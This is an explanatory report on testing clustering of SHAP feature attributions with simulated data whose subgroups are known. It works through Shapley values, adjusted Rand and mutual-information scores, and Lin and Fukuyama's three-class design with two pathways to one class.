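# Simulated data with known subgroups as a test of feature-attribution methods

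## Attributions, subgroups and the reason for simulating data

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a statistical model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. Researchers, many of them in medicine, also use these numbers to look for cases that have the same label for different reasons. For example, physicians diagnose type 2 diabetes from blood glucose, which can run high because the body makes too little insulin or because it responds poorly to the insulin it makes. *African immigrants with type 2 diabetes present with three physiologic subtypes* (Huefner, Ntabadde and colleagues, 2026) reports glucose tolerance tests of 633 African-born adults living around Washington, DC, 44 of whom had previously undiagnosed diabetes. Of these, 20 were short of insulin, 13 were resistant to it and 11 were both. Glucose levels during the test did not differ between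 the first two groups. A physician who knows only the diagnosis therefore cannot tell which of these patients are short of insulin, although those patients are more likely to need insulin therapy.

Huefner and colleagues could separate the groups because they measured insulin as well as glucose. For many conditions, nobody knows which second measurement would separate the groups, so researchers try to recover them from a model that predicts the diagnosis. A pathway is one of several distinct combinations of feature values that lead to the same class, and a subgroup is the set of cases that share a pathway.

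### Classifiers, log-odds and softmax

A classifier is a model that takes the features of a case (age, waist circumference, a blood test) and returns a probability for each class. It learns to do so from cases that already carry a label. When there are two classes, a logistic model first computes an unbounded score, the log-odds, and then converts that score into a probability p:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

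A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.1 to about −2.2. Log-odds suit explanation because contributions can add up to any total and the corresponding probability will still be between 0 and 1.

With three classes the model computes three scores, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p₁ = exp(f₁) / ( exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + exp(f₃) )

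The formulas for p₂ and p₃ have the same denominator, with exp(f₂) or exp(f₃) as the numerator. Adding the same number to all three scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves every probability unchanged, so a modeller can fix one score at 0. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) does this with the third score in its simulated data. The third class then has probability 1 / (1 + exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)), and f₁ becomes the log-odds of class 1 against class 3. For example, scores of 2, −1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 0.37 and 1, which sum to 8.76, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11.

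### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the outcome of a game among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat a model's features as the players and its output as the outcome. They call the resulting attributions SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values.

The definition needs one auxiliary quantity. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S take the values they have in the case at hand and the remaining features are unknown. Now reveal the features one at a time. Each feature receives the change in v that occurs when its turn comes. That change usually depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model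 predictions*, write it in the form that is easiest to use by hand:

φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, and B is the set of features that precede feature i in a given order. The more common version groups the orders that share the same B and gives each B the weight |B|! (M − |B| − 1)! / M!.

A function with a product term shows what the averaging does. The example is worked here and comes from no source. Take

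f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages 0, and consider the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. With nothing revealed, the average output v(∅) is 0. With only x₁ revealed it is 3, because the terms containing x₂ average out. With only x₂ revealed it is 2. With both revealed it is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
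| x₂ first, then x₁ | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

The product term is worth 4 here, and each feature gets half of it, so x₁ gets its own 3 plus 2, and x₂ gets its own 2 plus 2. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give a medical example. Their model outputs a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and almost nothing for anyone else, and the average risk is 20. SHAP divides the patient's 60 points above the average equally, giving 30 to fever and 30 to cough. When they asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points, the equal split was the most common answer.

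Attributions are calculated for one case at a time and can differ a good deal between cases. For x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2, the same function gives v(∅) = 0, then −3 with x₁ alone, −2 with x₂ alone, and −3 − 2 + 4 = −1 with both. If x₁ comes first, it receives −3 and x₂ receives +2. If x₂ comes first, it receives −2 and x₁ receives +1. The averages are −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. So a feature that the model uses twice can have an attribution of exactly zero for a case where its two effects cancel.

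In both cases the attributions sum to the output, 9 and −1, but only because the average output was 0. The general rule is additivity:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − average of f

The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. If the population changes so that x₁ averages 1 instead of 0, while the function stays the same, the average output becomes 3. In the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, revealing x₁ now changes nothing in either order, because its value is the average, so its attribution falls from 5 to 0. Revealing x₂ raises the output from 3 to 9 in either order, so its attribution is 6, the full difference between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity "local accuracy". They prove that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with two further properties: a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's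 attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features have been revealed.

The sums grow quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and each needs its own average. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees, while software for other kinds of model usually estimates the values from samples. It is also harder to define "unknown" when features are correlated, because the analyst can then infer something about one feature from another. The examples above avoid this problem by using independent features.

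### From attributions to groups

A classifier with several classes gives each case one score per class, so each feature has one attribution per class. A feature may push a case towards class 1, push it away from class 2 and hardly affect class 3. Additivity holds for each class separately. With ten features and three classes, each case becomes a vector of 30 numbers, and the data set becomes a table with one row per case and 30 columns. The space containing these vectors is called attribution space.

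Lundberg and colleagues use the term "supervised clustering" for clustering the rows of that table instead of the raw features. One advantage is that attributions all share the units of the model's output. Raw features may come in dollars, metres or test scores, and an ordinary clustering method has to treat some number of dollars as equal to some number of metres. A feature with little influence on the output also has attributions close to zero, so it hardly affects which cases lie near each other.

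Lin and Fukuyama divide the procedure into five steps. First, they train a classifier using XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of decision trees, each trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Second, they compute the attributions. They take each case's values from a model that did not train on that case and average over repeated splits of the data, so that the attributions do not reflect chance patterns in the training set.

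The third step is to embed the vectors, which means drawing them as points on a plane. UMAP, the usual tool, arranges the points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close on the plane. The resulting plot is useful, but it doesn't reliably show how many groups there are. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, warn that UMAP can split data into false clusters and often misplaces clusters relative to one another.

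The fourth step is to cluster the points with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that DBSCAN, the predecessor of HDBSCAN, cannot find clusters of differing density because it applies a single density threshold to the whole data set. HDBSCAN removes that restriction by building a hierarchy of clusters. The last step is to interpret the clusters by comparing their average attributions and average raw values to see what the members of each have in common.

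Hospital researchers already use feature attributions to look for subgroups of patients. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* describes how researchers clustered 3,016 inpatients who fell and whom a model had correctly flagged, to group them by what drove their predicted risk, such as mobility, cognition or medication.

### Scoring the groups, and why researchers simulate

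A researcher can judge a clustering by comparing the groups it found with the true ones. Cluster names are arbitrary, so the usual scores ignore them. The Rand index considers every pair of cases and counts how often the two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that random groupings average 0. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) note in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that the ARI equals 1 exactly when the two groupings are identical up to relabelling. Scores below 0 mean agreement worse than chance.

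A small example, also worked for this report, shows how much the adjustment for chance matters. Six cases, a to f, have true groups abc and def, and a clustering returns ab and cdef. Of the 15 pairs, both groupings put 4 together (ab, de, df, ef) and keep 6 apart, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. The true grouping puts 6 pairs together and the clustering puts 7 together. Random groupings of the same sizes would therefore both put 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together on average, and both keep 15 − 6 − 7 + 2.8 = 4.8 apart. The agreement expected by chance is 7.6/15, or 0.51, so the ARI is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.32, about a third of the possible improvement on chance.

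Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing a case's group in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its group in the other, with the same kind of correction for chance as the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when the sizes are uneven and some groups are small.

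Both scores need a reference grouping to compare with, and real data seldom supply one. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, uses the ARI to compare one clustering of the participants with another. This is a sensible check of whether the groups are stable and whether they add anything to simpler measures such as age, but two clusterings can agree closely and both be wrong about the disease. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (Zheng, Allam and colleagues, 2026) looks for subtypes of the confusion that can follow surgery. It uses synthetic data mainly because nobody can compare discovered subtypes with true ones in real patients.

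In a simulation, the researcher defines the subgroups first, then writes a data-generating function, which is a formula with known coefficients that turns features into class probabilities. The researcher draws the features at random and draws each label according to its probabilities. Some designs, including that of Zheng and colleagues, use fixed rules instead of probabilities. The classifier receives only the features and labels. The researcher sets aside the record of subgroup membership until the clustering is finished, then scores the clusters against it.

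Researchers can also use the known formula to check the attributions themselves. But a trained classifier only approximates that formula, so the feature effects it uses may differ from those in the formula. Researchers disagree over whether an attribution should match the effects in the data-generating formula (the data truth) or the effects the trained model uses (the model truth).

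## A three-class simulation with two pathways to one class

A complete formula makes it easier to compare data truth with model truth. Lin and Fukuyama published one in October 2025 and used it again in April 2026 with more types of classifier. It has ten features, but two of them decide most of the labels, so a reader can work through much of it by hand. Two pathways lead to one of the three classes, so a method that finds subgroups should split that class in two.

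### Building the data

Four steps reproduce the design.

1. Draw 1,500 cases with ten features each, x₁ to x₁₀. Every feature is independent of the others and uniform between −5 and 5, which means that all values in that range are equally likely.
2. Draw 16 coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Eight belong to the score for Class 1 and eight to the score for Class 2. The same 16 coefficients apply to every case.
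3. Compute three scores for each case:

f₁ = 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂ + (eight weak terms in x₃ to x₁₀)

f₂ = 4x₁x₂ − 4x₁ − 4x₂ + (eight other weak terms in x₃ to x₁₀)

f₃ = 0

4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula and draw each case's label at random according to those probabilities.

Each weak term is one feature multiplied by one of the random coefficients. Anyone who repeats the procedure will draw different coefficients and so get a slightly different classification problem. Lin and Fukuyama have published the code for their experiment. Their plots number the features from 0, so their "Feature 0" and "Feature 1" are x₁ and x₂ here.

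### What each term does

With f₃ fixed at 0, f₁ is the log-odds of Class 1 against Class 3, and f₂ is the log-odds of Class 2 against Class 3.

The product term 4x₁x₂ is identical in both scores. When x₁ and x₂ have the same sign it is positive and raises f₁ and f₂ together, which counts against Class 3. When the signs differ it is negative and lowers both, which favours Class 3. It cannot help to choose between Class 1 and Class 2, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Leaving out the weak terms,

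f₁ − f₂ = 8(x₁ + x₂)

so Class 1 beats Class 2 whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive. A few cases, worked here with the weak terms at zero, show how the terms combine.

| x₁ | x₂ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | 12 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −36 | −36 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 3 | −36 | −36 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4 | −16 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −16 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

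The cases (3, −3) and (−3, 3) lie on the two pathways to Class 3. Their values of x₁ and x₂ are opposite, but their scores are identical, so a classifier that had learned the formula perfectly would give them the same probabilities. Class averages would not show the difference either, because the two pathways mirror each other and both features average about zero across Class 3.

### How much of the square belongs to Class 3

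Lin and Fukuyama expect Class 1 where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, Class 2 where both are negative, and Class 3 where the signs differ. That would put half of the cases in Class 3. But the cases (3, −0.5) and (0.5, −3) in the table have opposite signs and do not belong to Class 3. For (3, −0.5), the product is only −1.5 while the sum is 2.5, so the separate terms outweigh the product.

The following calculation, also worked here, finds how common such cases are. It keeps the weak terms at zero and gives each point of the square to its most likely class. The score f₁ is positive when

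x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ > 0

For a positive x₁, this rearranges to

x₂ > −x₁ / (1 + x₁)

So Class 1 extends below the x₁ axis, into the quadrant that the description gives to Class 3. The extension is a strip 0.5 deep at x₁ = 1 and 0.83 deep at x₁ = 5. Its area is the integral of x/(1 + x) from 0 to 5. Since x/(1 + x) equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), the integral is

5 − ln 6 = 5 − 1.792 = 3.208

Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves f₁ unchanged, so Class 1 also has a strip of the same size beside the positive x₂ axis. Reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ turns f₁ into f₂, so Class 2 has two strips of that size beside the negative axes. None of the strips overlap, because x₁ + x₂ is positive in the Class 1 strips and negative in the Class 2 strips.

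The whole square has area 100, and the two opposite-sign quadrants make up 50. Taking away four strips leaves 50 − 12.83 = 37.17, so Class 3 covers 37.2% of the square and each of its pathways 18.6%. Classes 1 and 2 cover 31.4% each. The exact condition for Class 3 fits on one line:

x₁x₂ < −|x₁ + x₂|

The published class counts agree with this. Of the 450 test cases in the 2026 experiment, 170 belong to Class 3. The calculation gives 167 and the quadrant description gives 225, with chance variation of about 10 cases either way. The 2025 test set has 159 Class 3 cases. The weak terms move cases across the boundaries in both directions, so the expected share stays close to 37%.

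The quadrant description is therefore correct for cases whose signs match, which never fall in Class 3 when the weak terms are zero, but wrong for about a quarter of the cases whose signs differ. Cases with one negative feature make up a fifth of Class 1.

An error of this size would matter to anyone who used the quadrants as the true groups when scoring a clustering. Suppose a method recovered Class 1, Class 2 and the two halves of Class 3 perfectly. In a large sample, two randomly chosen cases would share a recovered group with probability 0.266 and a quadrant with probability 0.250. They would share both with probability

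2 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.0321² + 2 × 0.186² = 0.198

and neither with probability 1 − 0.266 − 0.250 + 0.198 = 0.682. The two groupings would thus agree on 88.0% of pairs. Chance alone would give 0.266 × 0.250 + 0.734 × 0.750 = 61.7%, so the adjusted Rand index would be (0.880 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) = 0.69. A flawless clustering would look mediocre. Lin and Fukuyama do not run into this, because they compare their clusters with the design by means of plots and averages and calculate no agreement score. Anyone who does want a score should define the groups by class first, and then split only Class 3 by the sign of x₁.

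### Eight weak features

Features x₃ to x₁₀ are weak, but they all affect the class probabilities, because a coefficient drawn from a normal distribution is practically never zero. In the 2026 paper, Lin and Fukuyama describe these features as "all noise by construction", which would be accurate only if their coefficients were exactly zero. In the 2025 paper, they more accurately call one of the eight "a less impactful feature by design".

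We can calculate how weak they are from the variances. A feature that is uniform between −5 and 5 has variance 10²/12 = 8.33. The variances of independent terms add up. The variances of the product and the separate terms in x₁ and x₂ also add up, because these terms are uncorrelated here.

| Part of f₁ | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4x₁x₂ | 16 × 8.33² = 1,111 | 33.3 |
| 4x₁ + 4x₂ | 2 × 16 × 8.33 = 267 | 16.3 |
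| All main terms | 1,378 | 37.1 |
| Eight weak terms, on average | 8 × 1 × 8.33 = 67 | 8.2 |

The figure for the weak terms is an average over possible draws of the coefficients, and most draws give a standard deviation between about 6 and 10. For most cases, the main terms are so much larger that the weak ones cannot change the most likely class.

Near a class boundary, the weak terms can change the predicted class. For example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.6 give f₁ = −0.8 and f₂ = −4. With the weak terms at zero, Class 3 has probability 0.68 and Class 1 has 0.31. The feature x₃ has a coefficient of 1 in f₁ and 0 in f₂, so raising it from 0 to 3 raises f₁ to 2.2 and the probability of Class 1 to 0.90. An explanation of this case that gave x₃ no credit would omit the feature that changed the prediction from Class 3 to Class 1.

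Calling x₃ to x₁₀ "noise" affects how a researcher scores an attribution method, because any attribution to a noise feature would be an error. These features have real effects, so a researcher who judges by data truth would instead count attributions of zero as errors.

Other designs do contain irrelevant features. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three-class problems with 20 features, only five or six of which were used to compute the scores. The study measured the share of total attribution that went to the other features. For SHAP, this share was 16% when the scores were linear and 50% when they contained products of features. Each neural network had fitted its training labels perfectly, including the random errors, and may have used irrelevant features to do so, so these figures do not show that SHAP misdescribed the models.

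### Accuracy and the four groups

For the 2026 experiment, Lin and Fukuyama trained three classifiers on 70% of the cases and tested them on the other 450. The classifiers were XGBoost, a neural network and a single decision tree, which reaches each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The table gives each model's overall accuracy and its recall for each class, the proportion of that class's test cases it labelled correctly.

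| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall, Class 1 | Recall, Class 2 | Recall, Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Always guessing Class 3 would score 0.38. A stronger baseline is a rule that applies the quadrant description using only the signs of x₁ and x₂. This rule would be right for 87.2% of cases with the weak terms at zero, based on the areas above, and for somewhat fewer with them included. The decision tree is not clearly better than this rule, but XGBoost and the neural network are, so they must have learned something about the curved boundaries, the weak features or both.

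All three models did worst on Class 3. Its regions border both other classes along the edges of the strips, while Classes 1 and 2 meet only around the centre of the square, so most of the close decisions involve Class 3. XGBoost had reached only 0.90 in the 2025 experiment. The random coefficients, the model's tuning and chance could each explain some of the difference.

Lin and Fukuyama first looked for groups in a UMAP plot of the ten raw features. No groups appeared, as expected, because independent uniform features fill their range evenly and leave no dense regions for a clustering method to find. However, a plot of x₁ against x₂ with the classes in different colours would show the regions, so Lin and Fukuyama overstate the result when they call the classes "indistinguishable by construction". Without labels, UMAP cannot identify which two features matter, and x₁ and x₂ contribute only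 a fifth of the average squared distance between cases.

Lin and Fukuyama then made the same kind of plot from the attributions. For all three classifiers it showed four main groups, one for Class 1, one for Class 2 and two for Class 3. XGBoost had also produced four groups in the 2025 experiment. They averaged the raw features within each group and found that the two Class 3 groups matched the two pathways in the formula. In one group x₁ was positive and x₂ negative on average, and in the other the signs were reversed.

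They checked this with a plot they devised, which represents a feature's three attributions for a case as an arrow in three dimensions. Laying a group's average arrows end to end, largest first, gives a path from the average prediction to the prediction for that group. The paths for the two Class 3 groups took different routes but ended close together, and the longest steps in both came from x₁ and x₂.

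### Choices behind any such design

The two pathways in this simulation exist only in the formula. A simulation can also build the subgroups into the features. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) generated 16 clusters of cases, one at each corner of a four-dimensional cube, and added further features to make 50. They then merged three clusters into one class and the remaining 13 into another, and trained a classifier using only the merged class labels. The groups are already present in the raw data, although the extra features may hide them, so this simulation tests whether attributions make existing groups easier to see. Lin and Fukuyama instead test whether attributions can reveal groups that leave no trace in the unlabelled features.

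Schulz and colleagues made their clusters with *sklearn.datasets.make_classification*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It places normally distributed clusters around the corners of a cube and assigns an equal number of them to each class. The user can add redundant features, which are combinations of the informative ones, and useless features, which are random. Researchers can score clusters against the true grouping, but the function supplies no coefficients, so they have no formula to compare the attributions with.

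A formula also lets the designer control how much of the signal comes from interactions, meaning effects that depend on two features jointly. In Lin and Fukuyama's design, the product term's share of the variance of the main terms is fixed at 1,111/1,378, or 81%. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, varied the share. They built one score from single-feature effects and another from products, and mixed them so that interactions supplied 0, 10, 25, 50 or 75% of the variance. In separate runs, they held the mixture constant and raised the correlation between features from 0.30 to 0.85. If a method does worse in one of these series, the researcher can attribute the decline to the property that was varied. Selbæk and Hammer also averaged over ten independent draws of each replicated design, and Katakam averaged over four. Lin and Fukuyama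 report one data set per paper, so their results don't show how often a new draw would give the same four groups.

Reducing the coefficients of the separate x₁ and x₂ terms from 4 to 1 would make the quadrant description fit better. By the same integral as before, each strip would shrink from 3.21 to 1.06, and Class 3 would grow to 45.8% of the square. But f₁ − f₂ would then be only 2(x₁ + x₂), so Classes 1 and 2 would be harder to tell apart near the centre.

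Simulations also differ in which cases the noise affects. When labels are drawn from softmax probabilities, nearly all the unexpected labels go to cases whose top two scores are close. A case with scores of 60, 12 and 0 will in practice always be in Class 1. Katakam's noise also matters mostly near ties, because it shifts the scores slightly before each case is assigned to the class with the highest score. The scikit-learn generator instead assigns random classes to a fraction of the cases, 1% by default, regardless of how clear-cut they are.

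| Choice | Lin and Fukuyama's design | Other designs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pathways | Two to Class 3, one to each other class | Three to one class and 13 to the other (Schulz and colleagues) | How many groups a method has to find |
| Main effects or interactions | Both, with 81% of the main variance from one product | Interactions from 0 to 75% of the variance (Selbæk and Hammer) | How much of the formula single-feature effects can reproduce |
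| Feature distribution | Independent and uniform | Correlated and normal (Selbæk and Hammer); clustered at corners (Schulz and colleagues) | Whether the raw data already contain groups, and what it means for a feature to be unknown |
| Weak and irrelevant features | Eight weak, none irrelevant | 14 or 15 irrelevant out of 20 (Katakam) | Whether a non-zero attribution can count as an error |
| Class balance | 31%, 31% and 37%, as a result of the coefficients | Set directly by the user (scikit-learn) | How many cases the classifier has for learning each pathway |
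| Noise | Labels drawn from softmax probabilities | Noise added to the scores (Katakam); classes reassigned at random (scikit-learn) | The best accuracy any classifier can reach, and which cases have misleading labels |

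## The case that clustering attributions reveals hidden subgroups

Lin and Fukuyama interpret the groups in their plots as cases that received similar predictions for similar reasons. They rely on Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 argument for supervised clustering, in which a model trained to predict the outcome of interest determines how much each feature counts.

### How attributions weight the features

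An analyst who clusters raw features can remove the units by rescaling every feature to the same spread, but then an irrelevant feature counts as much as a decisive one. Attributions remove the units without this drawback. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model with independent features, worked here. The attribution of feature j is its coefficient βⱼ multiplied by the distance of xⱼ from its average, so the squared distance between cases a and b in attribution space is

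distance² = Σ βⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)²

Each feature's contribution to the squared distance between two people's attributions is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing. Suppose the log-odds of a high income rise by 0.5 for each year of schooling and by 0.00002 for each dollar of savings. Two people who differ by two years of schooling and $10,000 in savings then differ by 1 in the attribution for schooling and by 0.2 in the attribution for savings. Schooling accounts for 1 of the total squared distance of 1.04. In the raw data, savings would account for 100,000,000 of 100,000,004. Recording savings in thousands of dollars would multiply the coefficient by 1,000 and leave the attributions unchanged.

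Lundberg and colleagues tried the idea on US census data. They trained XGBoost to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, computed attributions for 2,000 people and clustered the attributions. Several distinct groups appeared, each with its own set of features driving the prediction.

They also compared SHAP with Ando Saabas's older method, which follows a case down each decision tree and credits features only in the order they appear on that path. They started with every person in a separate group, merged similar groups step by step, and recorded how much of the variation in the model's output the groups still explained. Groups based on SHAP explained more than groups based on the older method, both for the census data and for a data set used to predict Alzheimer's patients' cognitive scores from gene activity.

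This comparison fairly tests whether people in the same group receive similar predictions, but not whether the groups separate different pathways. Merging two groups with the same average prediction does not reduce the explained variation, however different the reasons behind the predictions, and two pathways to one class can easily have the same average prediction.

### Different reasons for the same class

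In 2019, Schulz and colleagues considered the question of pathways in relation to disease subtypes. They point out that the most obvious differences between people's brain scans may come from sex or age, so clustering the scans may find those differences instead of two forms of an illness. They expect clustering attributions to work better for two reasons. Attributions for features that are irrelevant to the diagnosis should shrink towards zero, as in the linear example. An attribution also depends on the nearby part of the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to the other. If two subtypes lie near parts of the boundary that face in different directions, their attributions should differ too.

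A small constructed example shows the argument at its strongest. Suppose everyone who carries gene variant A, variant B or both develops a disease. Half of the population carries each variant, independently of the other. A perfect model outputs 1 for the three quarters of people who fall ill and 0 for the rest, so its average output is 0.75.

For a person with A only, revealing A first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and then revealing that B is absent changes nothing. Revealing the absence of B first lowers the output to 0.5, and then revealing A raises it to 1. The credit to A is therefore 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other, or 0.375 on average. The credit to B averages −0.125. The same steps give the other rows.

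| Variants carried | Model output | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| B only | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Both | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The model gives all three groups of patients the same output, yet each group has its own place in attribution space.

Adding 48 irrelevant variants, each also carried by half of the population, obscures these groups in the raw data. Two patients who both carry A but not B differ on 24 variants on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A patient with only A and a patient with only B differ on 26 on average, because they also differ on A and B. That increase of 2 is smaller than the standard deviation. In attribution space the irrelevant variants contribute nothing, so the squared distance is 0 within a group and 0.5 between these two groups.

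### Merging known classes

To test the argument on cases whose hidden group was known, Schulz and colleagues took data with several labelled classes and merged the classes into two. The merged label stands for a diagnosis such as "ill", and the original classes for the subtypes that a physician cannot see. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on the merged labels alone. They then computed SHAP values, clustered them and used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to measure how well the clusters matched the original classes. For comparison, they clustered the raw features in the same way.

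They used four data sets:

- The synthetic set has the 16 clusters at the corners of a cube, merged three against 13.
- Fashion-MNIST consists of 70,000 small grey images of ten types of clothing. They merged three types against seven.
- The brain-imaging set has 164 measurements from the scans of 10,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The classes are four age bands of equal size, and they merged the youngest and oldest bands against the middle two.
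- The cancer set has 60,498 measurements of gene activity from each of 8,500 patients. The classes are six immune subtypes of tumour, merged three against three.

The table gives the AMI for each set. The last two columns show the scores after t-SNE reduced the data to two dimensions. Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together.

| Data set | Raw features | Attributions | Raw features, t-SNE | Attributions, t-SNE |
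|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Brain imaging | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cancer | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Attributions score higher than raw features in every row. In three of the four sets, the gain without t-SNE is between 0.51 and 0.61, enough to go from almost no match to a good one. The cancer result is the most impressive, because the subtypes are real and the raw data have tens of thousands of features. The journal version, *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space* (Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, 2020), reports the same scores.

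The brain-imaging gain is only 0.11, and the final score of 0.15 is much closer to chance than to a perfect match. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless name this set, alongside the cancer data, as their most compelling evidence. The score may be low because age is continuous. People just on either side of a cut-off have nearly the same age and probably similar brains, so the merged classes must have been hard to predict. If a classifier has learned little, its attributions contain little structure to cluster. The paper does not report its classifiers' accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether the prediction or the clustering failed.

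The raw score of 0.00 for Fashion-MNIST is also odd. Trousers and T-shirts have quite different outlines, so one would expect clustering the pixels to separate them at least partly. Part of the gain on this dataset may be due to a poor baseline.

Schulz and colleagues also report that t-SNE raises scores more for attributions than for raw features, with an average gain of 0.13 compared with 0.06. This difference comes entirely from the synthetic set, where t-SNE raised the score for attributions from 0.59 to 0.97. On the other three sets, the average gain is 0.04 for attributions and 0.11 for raw features.

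Another difficulty with the merged-class design is that the original classes need not be pathways. In the example of the two gene variants, the disease might depend on A alone. A researcher has separate labels for patients with A and B and for patients with A only, and merges them into "ill". A perfect model does not use B, so every patient has an attribution of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and no clustering method could separate the two original classes. This result is correct, because all the patients are ill for the same reason, but it would get a low AMI. The score of 0.59 on the synthetic set may therefore understate how well the method finds pathways, since some neighbouring corners of the cube may differ only in a feature that the merged label hardly depends on.

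Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, proposed a similar method, but they cluster the attributions separately within each class that the model predicts and treat more than one cluster as a sign of hidden structure. For example, a model trained to tell apples from oranges might recognise red and green apples by different colours, although it labels both as apples. Clustering within each class is useful because attributions nearly always separate the classes that the model was trained to separate, so information already in the labels can inflate the score of a clustering computed over all the cases at once.

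### Groups that only the labelling rule creates

In all these merged-class tests, the hidden classes already differ in their raw features, and attributions help by discarding the features that obscure the classes. Lin and Fukuyama's pathways exist only in the labelling rule, so attributions can reveal them only if the model creates gaps that are absent from the features.

A single threshold can turn a smooth distribution into two separate groups of attributions, as an example worked for this report shows. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and let a model output 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. About 30.9% of values are above 0.5, so the average output is 0.309. Every case above the threshold has an attribution of 1 − 0.309 = 0.69, and every case below it has −0.31. Models built from decision trees consist of many such thresholds, so their attributions can form sharp groups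 even when the data have none.

Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of group in their study of delirium after surgery. Their synthetic cohort has 3,000 cases and 30 features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Rules on ten of the features define four phenotypes (observable types of patient), one without delirium and three with it. The classifier is trained with labels that mark each case only as positive or negative. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the share of random draws that satisfy each rule.

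| Phenotype | Label | Rule | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Negative | x₁, x₂ and x₃ all below 0 | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| β | Positive | x₁₂ above 0.5, and x₁₀ or x₁₁ above 0.5 | 0.309 × (1 − 0.691²) = 16.1% |
| γ | Positive | x₁₀ at most 0.5, x₁₃ above 0.5, x₁₄ at most 0.5 | 0.691² × 0.309 = 14.8% |
| δ | Positive | x₁₀ at most 0.5, x₁₅ at most 0.5, x₁₆ above 0.5 | 0.691² × 0.309 = 14.8% |

The positive phenotypes share x₁₀, a switch feature whose value controls which other features determine the label. When x₁₀ is above 0.5, only phenotype β is possible, and x₁₂ determines the label. When x₁₀ is lower, all three phenotypes are possible, and the other features determine the label.

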